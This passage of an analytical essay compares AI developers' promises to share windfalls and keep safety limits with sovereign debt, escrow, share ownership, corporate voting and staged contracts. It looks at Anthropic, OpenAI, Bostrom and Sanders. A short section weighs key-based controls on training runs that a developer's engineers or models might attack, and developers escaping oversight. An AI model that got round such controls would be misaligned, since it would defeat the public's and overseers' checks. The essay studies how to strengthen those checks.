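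Other creditors have to rely on whatever revenue is left, and may not know how much that is. *How China Lends*, an earlier study of 100 contracts with borrowers in 24 countries, found clauses that forbid the borrower to reveal the debt's terms or even its existence. Some contracts also commit the borrower to keep the debt out of any collective restructuring. AidData's *How China Lends 2.0* found the same practices in a larger sample. In 2011 Chad signed a $2 billion agreement with China Eximbank that would have used oil revenue in this way. Chad cancelled it two years later, after the International Monetary Fund objected that other creditors would rank behind the Chinese bank.

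None of this research measures how much more reliably governments repay secured loans. Simply comparing default rates would be misleading, because Chinese lenders ask for collateral more often when a country is risky. But the lenders' choice of collateral is informative. They could have asked for mortgages on the railways and power stations they financed, but they usually chose cash flows that started outside the borrower's reach.

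### The Chad–Cameroon pipeline

Chad had agreed to route its oil money through a foreign account in an earlier deal. That deal is the closest precedent for a promise to share a windfall. In the late 1990s, Chad was one of the world's poorest countries, and a group of oil companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to develop its southern oilfields and build a pipeline through Cameroon to the sea. The companies and their banks would go ahead only if an international development agency took part. This gave the World Bank considerable influence, although the Bank and its private-sector arm provided only about 9% of the estimated $3.7 billion cost.

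The Bank required Chad to spend the money on reducing poverty. *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009), by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes the arrangement. Under a 1999 Chadian law, $10 of every $100 in oil royalties would go into a Future Generations Fund, $72 to priority sectors such as health, education and transport, $4.50 to the region that produced the oil, and $13.50 to the general budget. The oil companies would pay the royalties into an escrow account in London, from which the Bank's loan would be repaid before any money went to Chad. A committee that included members of civil society would approve the spending.

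The Bank approved its loans in 2000. That August, Chad spent a large part of a $25 million signing bonus from the oil companies on military equipment. The agreement did not cover the bonus, so the spending broke no rule, but the Bank thought it contradicted the spirit of the deal.

Oil exports began in October 2003, more than a year ahead of schedule. The Bank had assumed a price of about $15 a barrel, but the average from 2004 to 2007 was $65. By the end of 2008 Chad had received almost $4.4 billion, 17 times the forecast. Meanwhile war had broken out across the border in Darfur, and the government faced a growing rebellion at home.

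In early 2005 Chad asked the Bank to let it change the law. The Bank refused, and on 29 December Chad changed it anyway. It abolished the Future Generations Fund, used the $36 million in it to cover the government's deficit, and added security to the list of priority sectors. A week later the Bank suspended payments on all its projects in Chad and froze the government's withdrawals from the London account.

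The freeze brought Chad back to negotiations within about two months. However, the oil companies stopped paying into the account for a time, at Chad's request and with a waiver from the Bank. There were unconfirmed reports that Chad had threatened to nationalise their operations. One person the evaluators interviewed said that from then on the "revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper".

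The Bank lifted the suspension in April 2006 and accepted the end of the Future Generations Fund. On 14 July it signed a new agreement under which Chad would spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors, which did not include security. *No oil on troubled waters*, in GlobalCapital, reported that Chadian campaigners called the Bank's trust in President Idriss Déby "inexplicable". The new target was stricter on paper than the old one, but in 2007 Chad spent only about 58% on those sectors as military spending rose sharply.

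In August 2008 the World Bank asked Chad to repay its loans early. Chad paid the outstanding $65.7 million, less than two weeks of that year's oil revenue, on 5 September. Four days later the Bank announced it was withdrawing, saying the arrangements "were not working" (statement reproduced in Climate Diplomacy's *World Bank cancel's oil deal with Chad* (2008)).

The Bank had the most influence before construction, when the companies would not build without it. After the pipeline opened in 2003, the Bank could no longer stop the project, but it could still block the revenue. It lost most of that power during the 2006 dispute, when the companies showed they would pay Chad by another route. When Chad missed the 2007 target, the Bank could threaten little except to leave.

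The frozen money was closer to a hostage than to collateral, because Chad badly wanted it but the Bank could not keep more than it was owed. The Bank was also under pressure to release a poor country's own revenue. A Chinese lender with a similar account has an advantage over the Bank because the importer that pays into the account is usually a state-owned company based in China. ExxonMobil and its partners, by contrast, had wells and a pipeline in Chad, so the government they were supposed to help restrain could pressure them.

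The evaluators blamed the failure mainly on a lack of commitment by Chad's government, which blamed the security crisis. They thought Chad would probably have spent less on the priority sectors without the Bank's involvement. That may be right, but an arrangement that depends on the government's commitment adds little to the government's promise. The Bank's task was also harder than collecting a debt. An account can hold back money until a creditor is paid, but it can't make a government spend the money it releases on schools instead of weapons.

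### Giving away shares before the profits arrive

A developer could have its customers pay a trustee, who would deduct the public's share and pass on the rest. This would have the same weakness as the London account if the customers depended on the developer more than on the trustee, since the developer could tell them to pay elsewhere. The revenue also might never arrive, as Gelpern and colleagues report of a road-building programme in Ghana that was to be financed from refined bauxite.

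Escrow can hold cash the developer has already earned, but the amount won't keep up with a windfall. A developer that would forfeit a $30 billion deposit by defaulting has a strong reason to pay if it owes $20 billion, but only a weak one if it owes $200 billion.

Shares rise in value with the company. A trustee who receives 5% of a developer worth $900 billion holds shares worth $45 billion. If the developer is later worth $20 trillion, those shares are worth $1 trillion, without any further payment from the developer. The developer kept its promise when it transferred the shares, at a cost of $45 billion. To go back on that promise, it would have to take value away from the trustee, who already owns the shares.

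| | Pledge of 5% of future profits | 5% of the shares, in a subsidiary that the developer controls | 5% of the shares, owned by an independent trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer gives up today | Nothing | Nothing yet | 5% of the company |
| What it must do later | Pay every year | Give the shares or their proceeds away | Treat the trustee like any other shareholder |
| How it could go back on the promise | Stop paying | Do nothing, or use the shares for something else | Shift value away from the trustee's shares, or cancel them |
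| Who might object | Anyone the contract allows to sue | Possibly its own stockholders | The trustee, and any shareholder who loses in the same way |

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund belongs in the middle column for as long as Anthropic owns it.

The trustee is safest if its shares are identical to those of founders and investors. If the developer earns $2 trillion and pays all of it out as dividends, a trustee with 5% of the shares receives $100 billion. Had the developer only pledged that money, it could keep it by not sending it. To withhold the same amount from a trustee with identical shares, it would have to withhold the other $1.9 trillion as well or openly treat one shareholder worse than the rest.

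The transfer has to be irrevocable, and the developer should have no power to appoint or dismiss the trustee, because it could otherwise regain control of the shares through the trustee. The trust also needs named beneficiaries, or an outside body acting for them, with the right to sue a trustee who neglects them. These terms remove the flexibility that Anthropic wanted from a subsidiary, and an irrevocable trust set up in 2026 might be stuck with a purpose that seems foolish by 2046.

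The trustee would also have to decide when to sell. If it sold everything at once, it would have $45 billion outside the developer's control, but no claim on a windfall. If it sold nothing, the public's whole claim would depend on how the developer treated its shareholders. Selling half would secure $22.5 billion and leave shares that would be worth $500 billion if the company's value reached $20 trillion.

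The developer's main objection is the price. A Windfall Clause costs nothing if there is no windfall, whereas handing over shares in advance costs the other shareholders 5% of the company whatever happens. A warrant that entitles the trustee to shares only above some very high valuation would be cheaper, but the developer would then have to issue the shares just when it had most to gain by refusing.

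### How value can leak out of the shares

A trustee with 5% of a company's shares today may have much less than 5% of the gains later. The most familiar reason is that the company issues new shares. This lowers the trustee's percentage, but the trustee loses money only if the company sells the new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose the trustee owns 50 million of one billion shares, each worth $900, and the company raises $65 billion, the amount that Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic raising in May 2026. If the company sells the new shares for $900 each, the trustee's shares are still worth $45 billion, because the company now has the extra cash.

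| What happens | Trustee's share of the company | Value of its stake afterwards | Value if the company reaches $20tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new shares | 5% | $45bn | $1tn |
| Company sells $65bn of new shares at $900 each | 4.7% | $45bn | $0.93tn |
| Company sells one billion new shares to insiders at $90 each | 2.5% | $24.75bn | $0.5tn |
| The same cheap sale, but the trustee buys 5% of the new shares | 5% | $49.5bn, after paying $4.5bn | $1tn |

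In the third case, insiders take about $20 billion from the trustee without taking any of its shares. The last row shows the usual remedy, a pre-emptive right, which lets existing shareholders buy part of any new issue on the same terms as everyone else. This protects the trustee completely here if it can raise $4.5 billion. A trust that owns only shares would need to sell some or borrow against them. The company could instead guarantee the trustee a permanent 5% stake free of charge, but the other shareholders would then have to give up a little more every time the company raised money.

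The company could also reduce the value of the trustee's stake by creating a new class of shares that receives, say, 90% of any value above $5 trillion. If the company were worth $20 trillion, the ordinary shares would be worth only $6.5 trillion in total, and the trustee's 5% of them would be worth $325 billion instead of $1 trillion. The trustee would need a right to veto such changes, or to receive its proportion of every new class.

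A company can pay no dividends without cheating, since it may have good uses for the money. But insiders may benefit in ways the trustee can't, such as very high pay or contracts with other companies they own. They might also care more about deciding what the most powerful models do than about dividends. The trustee could sell its shares on the stock market, but buyers would not pay much if they expected insiders to take all the benefits.

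The shares would lose their value even faster if the developer moved its important assets to another company. A developer can copy a model's weights to a new owner in hours, whereas moving a factory takes years. The trust deed could entitle the trustee to 5% of any company that receives the developer's models, staff or computing power. The trustee would still have to notice the transfer, and a developer could have the successor company train the next model itself so that there was nothing to transfer.

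Finally, the developer might stop recognising the trustee as an owner. Shares are entries in a register, and they have value because companies and courts respect them. A developer that could ignore the courts could delete the trustee from the register. Shareholders already rely heavily on the company to accept their claims. In May 2026, Anthropic warned investors that any sale or transfer of its shares without the board's approval was void, according to Caproasia. Private companies often have rules like this.

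Other shareholders might resist for fear that the developer would cancel their shares next, but they would also gain. Cancelling a trustee's 5% stake would make everyone else's shares worth about 5% more, and cancelling a 50% stake would double their value. A public stake large enough to matter in a windfall would therefore give the other owners more reason to accept its removal than a small one would.

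A share transfer is still considerably stronger than a pledge, which a developer can break by doing nothing. Taking shares back from a trustee requires lawyers, directors and probably a public fight with an owner who has money to spend on it. That difficulty adds to L, but it won't protect the shares from a developer so powerful that it no longer needs property law. The trustee would be most likely to keep assets it had already bought elsewhere with the proceeds of its shares, though even those would be at risk from a developer with a decisive strategic advantage.

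### What could secure a safety promise

Collateral for a windfall promise should be worth a lot to the holder, because the public wants the promise to produce money. A safety promise is meant to prevent a breach, since no payment could make up for a catastrophe. The better collateral for a safety promise may therefore be an asset that the developer would hate to lose and that nobody else can use, because the holder then has no reason to falsely claim a breach.

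The simplest version is a bond that an independent holder keeps if the developer exceeds an agreed limit. The earlier limit costs the developer $10 billion to observe. If a violation has a one in four chance of being detected, the bond must be larger than $40 billion to deter one, ignoring the risk of a wrongful forfeit.

A bond has an advantage over a fine of the same size when courts are slow. In the earlier example, ten years of litigation reduced a $30 billion penalty to the equivalent of $11.6 billion. If the developer had instead posted a $30 billion bond that earned 10% a year, the rate at which the developer discounts the future, it would have grown to about $78 billion by the time of the judgment. Losing that would be equivalent to losing $30 billion today, so the developer would gain nothing by dragging out the case.

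Williamson's worry that whoever receives a bond might invent a breach to collect it applies here, because money is valuable to everyone. The body that decides whether a breach occurred should therefore not receive the bond or depend on anyone who does. A government that was short of revenue, or that disliked the developer, would be a poor choice to fill both roles.

A cash bond also becomes too small as the developer grows. A bond made of the developer's own shares would hold up better because its value would rise with the company's. With a one in four chance of detection, the threat of losing 5% of the company deters any breach that would gain the developer less than 1.25% of the company's value. That is $11.25 billion when the company is worth $900 billion, and $250 billion when it is worth $20 trillion. But the shares would deter nothing if the developer expected the breach to leave whoever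 held them unable to enforce any claim against it.

Other people could also hold something the developer needs to operate. Williamson cites the economist Benjamin Klein's example of a franchise company that makes its franchisees rent their premises from it on short leases. A franchisee that lowers its standards can lose the lease, along with whatever it spent fitting out the building. An independent body could similarly own the land under a developer's data centres and end the lease if the developer broke a safety limit. The developer would lose the power connections, cooling systems and anything else it could not move, while the landlord would gain little from an empty data centre.

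This depends on someone being able to evict the developer, but technical controls might not. For example, a developer could build its data centres so that no large training run can start without digital keys held by several outside bodies. Unlike a bond, the keys could prevent a breach, and the bodies holding them could use them only to refuse permission.

The keys would have to control every large cluster of chips the developer could use, including rented ones. They would also have to resist attack by the developer's engineers and models, which would have unlimited physical access to the machines. The key-holders would need to be less vulnerable to pressure from the developer than the oil companies were to pressure from Chad. A key-holder that relied on the developer's models, or had an office next to its headquarters, might be persuaded to issue a waiver.

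If the developer decided to build new data centres without the controls, the controls in its existing ones would restrain it only until the new ones were ready. If building them took two years and cost $100 billion, the outside bodies would have at most two years' warning, and only if they could see the construction.

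## Ownership and voting power inside the firm

Courts, sanctions and collateral all depend on someone taking something away from the debtor. A government that defaults may also hurt its own citizens, who often hold its bonds directly or through their banks and pension funds. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) surveys the research on why states repay and finds limited support for theories that rely on outside sanctions or exclusion from credit, and more for explanations based on the domestic costs of default.

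The domestic harm from a default matters for AI promises because it grows with the size of the default. A government that withholds $100 billion from its own citizens hurts them about ten times as much as one that withholds $10 billion. If the people who controlled a developer were also the people it owed, L would rise with s, and the promise could hold however rich the developer became.

The evidence that defaulting hurts governments at home is mixed. In a 2009 study, Borensztein and Panizza found that ruling parties lost an average of 16 percentage points of support in elections after a default. But defaults tend to come during slumps, when voters would probably have punished the government anyway. Eberhardt compared four theories and found that reputation mattered more than domestic politics. Governments also default on their own citizens fairly often. Reinhart and Rogoff counted about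 70 open defaults on domestic debt since 1800, against about 250 on foreign debt.

### Who holds the debt when it falls due

Gennaioli, Martin and Rossi (2014) argued that governments repay partly because domestic banks hold so much of their debt. A bank with capital of 8 and assets of 100, including 10 in government bonds, would lose 4, half its capital, if the government cut the value of its bonds by 40%. To restore its ratio of capital to assets without raising new money, the bank would have to shrink its assets from 96 to 50, mostly by lending less to local firms. The three economists found that private credit fell after defaults, and fell further where banks held more public debt. In a later study of over 20,000 banks, they found government bonds made up about 9% of the average bank's assets.

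Foreign lenders can benefit from this protection too. Broner, Martin and Ventura (2010) considered a government that is willing to default on foreigners but unwilling to hurt its own citizens. Suppose foreigners hold bonds promising 100, and everyone expects the government to pay only citizens. The bonds are then worth nothing to a foreigner and 100 to a citizen, so citizens bid the price up to nearly 100 and buy them all. When payment falls due, the government pays because its citizens hold the bonds. The foreigners already have their money from the sale, and the country is about 100 poorer, much as if the government had paid them directly.

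The government would rather prevent these trades, or pay only the citizens who owned bonds from the start. The argument therefore holds only if the government can't easily close the market, buyers have enough money, and the government can't or won't trace who owned the bonds before.

In principle, the same method could help foreigners who are owed part of an AI windfall. The US government might force a developer to pay Americans but have no interest in collecting for anyone else. If the developer had issued tradable certificates, foreign holders could sell them to Americans for nearly their full value. OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises don't give the public anything it could sell.

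Another problem with tradable certificates is that poor recipients might sell them long before the windfall. Many Russians sold their privatisation vouchers very cheaply in the early 1990s. If the same happened here, investors would own most of the claims when the money arrived. The developer might well pay those investors, but it would no longer be sharing its gains with the public.

### England after 1688

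Another way to protect lenders is to give them a say in whether the debtor pays. The best-known example comes from England. Early Stuart kings forced their subjects to lend, and in 1672 Charles II stopped most payments to the bankers who had lent to him. After Parliament replaced James II in the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not raise taxes or set aside laws without Parliament's consent, and Parliament met every year.

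North and Weingast (1989) argued that these changes made the Crown's promises believable. Wealthy lenders to the government had allies in Parliament and often sat there themselves. Parliament could refuse the Crown money and had shown that it could remove a king. The Bank of England, which lenders founded in 1694, could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's approval. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

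Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for about four decades after the 1688 revolution, and moved with wars. Costs would probably have fallen faster if the new constitution had solved the problem at once. One possible reply is that lenders in the 1690s couldn't know the constitution would last, since James II was trying to return with French help. On that view, the constitution worked, but lenders needed decades to trust it. AI developers could become too powerful to control in much less time.

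David Stasavage objects more specifically that Parliament protected lenders best when their allies had a majority in it. The government borrowed more cheaply when the Whigs, the party closer to its creditors, controlled Parliament than when the Tories did. The Tories drew more support from landowners, whose taxes paid the interest.

The same condition applies to a developer. Suppose the people who control it own a fraction a of its shares and would receive a fraction b of the money it has promised. If they withhold a payment of P and the company distributes it to shareholders, they gain aP and lose bP. They have a financial reason to pay only if b is at least as large as a. Founders who own 10% of a developer and receive none of its promised $200 billion would gain $20 billion by withholding it. If a fund for the public controlled the same developer, owned 30% of the shares and was owed the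 whole $200 billion, withholding it would cost the fund a net $140 billion.

### Alaska's oil dividend

Recipients may not be able to protect a payment even when they can vote. Alaskans amended their constitution in 1976 to save part of the state's oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend from the fund's earnings, under a formula set by statute. The dividend is very popular. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending some of the earnings on government services.

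In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Alaska Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. One serving and two former state senators sued and lost in the state Supreme Court in 2017. The court held that the constitution protected the fund's principal, but that a statutory formula could not force the state to spend money. The legislature had to approve the dividend each year, and the governor could veto it.

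Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends. The state still did not follow the old formula in any year up to 2025, because paying full dividends would have meant cutting services or raising taxes, which the same voters also disliked.

The fund itself survived, which fits the earlier argument that assets handed over in advance are safer than promised payments. The comparison with a developer is imperfect because Alaska kept the money in public hands when it cut the dividend, whereas a developer that withheld a windfall would keep it for its owners. People would probably be angrier at the developer, but unlike Alaskans, they might have no vote.

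### Who can vote on what at Anthropic

Anthropic has separated votes from money more than almost any other large company. The cover of its S-1 describes five classes of share.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the vote on general matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
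| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Election and removal of most directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors, so they can decide it by themselves. New shares do not dilute that percentage. If most of the founders cannot agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that a founder could give away 98% of his or her shares and still have a say over the controlling vote.

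The trust elects the other four directors, but has limited control over one of their seats, the designated seat. According to a TechCrunch report that the Chinese outlet 凤凰网 relayed in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for this seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Anthropic's president, sits on the committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that stock exchange rules would normally require an independent committee, but exempt Anthropic because the trust controls its board.

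In a serious dispute, the founders and the trust would therefore each be sure of only three seats, and employees could decide the seventh. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if employees supported them.

The trustees have no financial reason to withhold money from the public, since Anthropic says they hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. But they would also lose nothing if the public went unpaid, whereas a member of Parliament who had lent to the Crown could lose a fortune. The existing trustees also choose new ones, and Zinner notes that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who calls relying on five people in this way "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

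The founders' position is harder to judge. They each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. If the company withheld $100 billion from the public and distributed it to shareholders, the founders would get about $10 billion. After giving away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, they would get only $2 billion. Keeping the pledge would weaken their financial motive to break other promises but leave their voting power intact. They might still want to keep the money inside the company, where they could decide how to use it.

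Giving away shares does not always mean giving up their votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund has no general vote because its shares are Class N. The shares would generally become voting shares if an unaffiliated owner received them, but the founders could still outvote that owner with their single share.

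Debtors have used votes against creditors before. Panizza and colleagues describe how the Dart family, which held $1.4 billion of Brazil's old loans, refused to join a restructuring of the country's debt in 1993. Under the loan agreement, a creditor with a large enough share could demand immediate repayment of everything. Brazil's central bank kept $1.6 billion of the same debt to stop the Darts from holding a large enough share. A New York court awarded the Darts their overdue interest but would not let them demand immediate repayment of the rest.

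### Changing the rules

The rights in this table are only as secure as the rules for amending them. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026), reports that under the charter before the flotation, the other shareholders could not override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several share classes.

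The agreement governing Anthropic's trust may have given shareholders a way round the trust's power. The agreement was not public, but loops presumed that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it did say that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Changing the structure after the flotation is still very difficult and needs the agreement of several parties, according to Stokel-Walker. Delaware law also gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would damage its rights, so the founders could not abolish the trust's share by amending the charter with their 50.1% alone. However, the people who are supposed to benefit from Anthropic's promises have no vote on amendments unless they own shares that entitle them to one.

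The founders' majority will also end at some point, because their share disappears once its holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors, and the board would switch to staggered three-year terms, which make it harder to replace quickly. After that, the trust would have the most influence. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its members include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of a global health charity.

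### Votes that people ignore

A board can have a clear legal right to act and still fail. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Employees revolted, and the company could not function without them. Investors also put pressure on the board. Altman was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had voted for it left.

OpenAI's present structure gives the Foundation more explicit powers. The Foundation can appoint and remove every company director, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. At Anthropic, it is less clear who has final authority over a dangerous release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the S-1, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to act through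 the directors they choose, who might not agree with them.

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that she thinks the OpenAI settlement is stronger than earlier proposals. But she added that with so many directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Employees may not keep their power to overrule a board. If AI systems did most of the work, a staff threat to resign would matter much less than it did in 2023. That could strengthen the board, since a chief executive could no longer rely on such a threat. It could also make the board irrelevant if the chief executive controlled the AI systems and told them to carry on. The directors would then need a court order that the state could still enforce.

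Internal votes still have one advantage over fines, which is that rising profits don't weaken them. A $30 billion fine is trivial to a developer with $2 trillion of profits, but a director who loses an election loses the job at any level of profit. This protection depends on whether the voters want the promise kept and whether managers still have to obey the voters.

### Spreading the shares across the world

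To give far more people a stake, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shareholders all over the world. Individuals, pension funds, charities and governments could all buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country.

Bostrom's main argument is that if powerful people in many countries owned shares, they would have a reason to defend the company's property rights, because their wealth would depend on them. They would also have less reason to join a dangerous race. Existing property law may be sturdier than a new, hastily designed international body.

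Bostrom also argues that global share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population. If they shared a nationalised project equally and everyone else got nothing, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which is slightly better but still extremely unequal. People with no savings would get nothing directly, unless a charity or a government bought shares for them.

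Control could be even more concentrated. In Bostrom's example, each Class A share has one vote and each Class C share has 1,000. If a company issued a billion Class A shares and 10 million Class C shares, the Class C holders would have 1% of the profits and 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both classes to be widely held, but the founders and governments who negotiated the terms might not.

The plan's protections could also make promises harder to enforce. Bostrom wants the US government to pledge not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes, and to make expropriation as difficult as possible. But nationalisation, special taxes and expropriation are also ways to make a developer share a windfall. If the government gave them up, the developer would sooner reach the point where no one could force it to share. On the other hand, Bostrom suggests spreading data centres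 across several countries, which could seize them if the United States broke its side of the bargain. Those countries might also use that power against the developer.

This plan is closest to Broner, Martin and Ventura's argument because it gives claims to people whom governments do not want to hurt. It protects shareholders better than it protects anyone relying on a promise from the company.

### A public stake in American developers

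Two other ideas would give the American public shares without asking people to buy them. The smaller is a 5% public stake in OpenAI, which has reportedly been discussed. At OpenAI's 2025 valuation of $500 billion, that stake would be worth $25 billion. The talks alone give the public no claim to shares, and how well a stake protected the public would depend on its terms. When the US government took almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it accepted no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A stake on those terms would give the public money if the company paid dividends or the government sold its shares, but very little control.

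In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a plan for a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A sovereign wealth fund would hold the shares, with voting rights and equal representation on each company's board. The fund would first make direct payments to Americans and later help pay for health care, education and housing. Sanders pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had also proposed public funds with stakes in AI. The article left the mechanics to a bill he had yet to introduce, and Congress had not enacted the plan by December 2026.

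With half the seats on a company's board, the government could block a decision it disliked, but it could not make the company pay a dividend if every other director refused. Existing share classes could weaken the government's control further. If the fund owned half of Anthropic's Class A shares and the founders kept their special share, the government would have just under 25% of the general vote. Sanders's bill would have to override such arrangements to give the government the control the article describes.

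The plan has the advantage that the government would take the shares while it could still make companies hand them over, so it would not need to trust a developer's promise about future profits. But the plan would serve only Americans, and a later Congress could spend the money on something else, as Alaska's politicians did.

| Arrangement | Stake | Votes for the holder | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
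| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About 5% | None at present | Recipients that Anthropic's board chooses |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Power to appoint and remove all directors | The Foundation's charitable causes |
| Bostrom's plan | Widely held | Depends on the share class | People and institutions that buy shares |
| Sanders's plan | 50% | Voting shares and half the board | Americans |

### When the regulator owns shares

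A government that owns part of a developer loses money when it restrains the developer. It already has this problem to some extent, because it taxes the profits. With a corporate tax rate of 21%, and ignoring other taxes, the government's interest in a safety limit that costs the developer $10 billion of profit looks like this:

| Public stake | Government's part of each extra dollar of profit | Cost to the government of enforcing the limit |
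|---|---|---|
| None | 21 cents | $2.1bn |
| 5% | 25 cents | $2.5bn |
| 50% | 60.5 cents | $6.05bn |

If the government thought the limit was worth $4 billion to its citizens, it would enforce the limit with no stake or a 5% stake, but not with a 50% stake. The objection is therefore fairly weak against a small stake but serious against Sanders's proposal.

Some evidence suggests that public ownership softens enforcement. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private power plants and water utilities under American environmental law. The publicly owned ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalised. Most of them belonged to local governments, which can appeal to politicians and have no shareholders who lose money from a fine, so a partly public developer might behave differently.

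Board seats could offset some of this by giving the government better information. In the earlier example, a developer breached a safety limit because doing so was worth $10 billion and carried only a one in four chance of paying a $30 billion penalty. If directors appointed by the government raised that chance to one in two, the expected penalty would be $15 billion, enough to deter a breach. But this assumes that the government always punishes the breaches its directors find. If it did so less than two thirds of the time, the expected penalty would fall below $10 billion and the developer would breach the limit again.

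A partial solution may be for a fund with its own trustees to hold the shares while a separate agency enforces the rules. The government as a whole would still gain from higher profits, but the officials who decided whether to penalise the developer would not manage the investment.

### Owners who gain from a breach

Shareholders may want a developer to break a safety promise if they get the profits and other people suffer most of the harm. An owner with a fraction k of the shares and a fraction h of the harm gains from a breach if

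kG > hH

where G is what the breach adds to the company's value and H is the expected harm to everyone. Suppose a breach would add $100 billion to the company's value and cause expected harm of $500 billion.

| Owner | Share of the company | Share of the harm | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 10% | Almost none | $10bn | Almost nothing |
| US public fund, if a quarter of the harm falls on Americans | 50% | 25% | $50bn | $125bn |
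| The same fund, if the harm falls mostly abroad | 50% | 5% | $50bn | $25bn |
| Fund for everyone in the world | 5% | 100% | $5bn | $500bn |

A public owner does not always oppose a breach. An American fund might welcome one if foreigners bore most of the risk. A fund holding a small stake on behalf of the whole world would have the strongest reason to object, but with 5% of the shares it would need special voting rights to stop a breach.

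Research on pollution suggests that owners respond to who bears the cost. A 1998 US Supreme Court decision gave some parent companies more protection from paying to clean up after their subsidiaries. Akey and Appel (2021) found that those subsidiaries' toxic emissions then rose by 5% to 9%.

The objection is weaker for the worst disasters. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the founders and shareholders too, so they could not leave other people to bear the harm. They might still take the risk if they thought it was very small or expected a rival to take it anyway.

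It therefore makes sense to give votes on safety to people who do not own shares. Anthropic's trustees own none, and the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. But many of Anthropic's employees do own shares, and employees could cast the deciding vote on the designated director in a dispute over whether to release a profitable but dangerous model.

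## Commitments made in stages as power grows

Directors, regulators and courts may all lose the power to make a developer keep its promise before its largest payment is due. One response is to split the promise into stages, so that much of it is due while they still have that power. This works only if, at each stage, everything the developer still owes is worth less to it than everything others can still take away or withhold.

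The rule has to count everything still owed, because a developer that defaults at one stage also escapes the later payments. Suppose it owes $25 billion a year for four years, and a court can fine it $30 billion once. Each payment is smaller than the fine, but a developer that defaults in the first year avoids $100 billion in payments. Splitting a payment into smaller ones therefore helps only if outsiders have more power over the developer early on than later, or if they contribute something new at each stage that they can withhold.

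### Rewarding the tempted party late

The theory comes from companies that invest in countries whose governments might seize the investment. Thomas and Worrall (1990), in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1994, modelled a company that decides each year how much to invest. The government then either accepts its agreed payment or seizes the whole output, in which case the company never invests again. The government keeps to the deal as long as

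t + αV ≥ r

where t is this year's agreed payment, r is the output it could seize, V is what the deal is worth to it from next year on, and α is the weight it gives to next year.

The company can raise V by promising larger payments later. The best contract for the company therefore starts with a small investment and no payment to the government, and both amounts rise over time. In the paper's example, half of all years are bad and produce nothing. In a good year an investment of I produces 4√I, so the most profitable investment is 1. With α at 7/8, one version of the best contract goes through the following stages, advancing one stage after each good year.

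| Stage | Investment | Output in a good year | Paid to the government in a good year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 2.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.61 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 3.36 | 0.25 |
| 4 and after | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.89 |

In the first stage the government could seize 2.03, but it would lose future payments worth just as much. If the company invested 1 immediately and promised the same later payments, the government could seize 4 and would do so. If α, which measures patience, is below two thirds, the company can never safely invest the full amount.

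Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, showed that this pattern is very general. Ray considered any long relationship in which the current stage of the agreement binds one side but the other can walk away. If the temptation to walk away is a real constraint, every efficient agreement eventually settles into the terms that are best for the tempted side. Before that, the bound side takes more than its share of the gains, and this phase lasts longer the more bargaining power that side had at the start.

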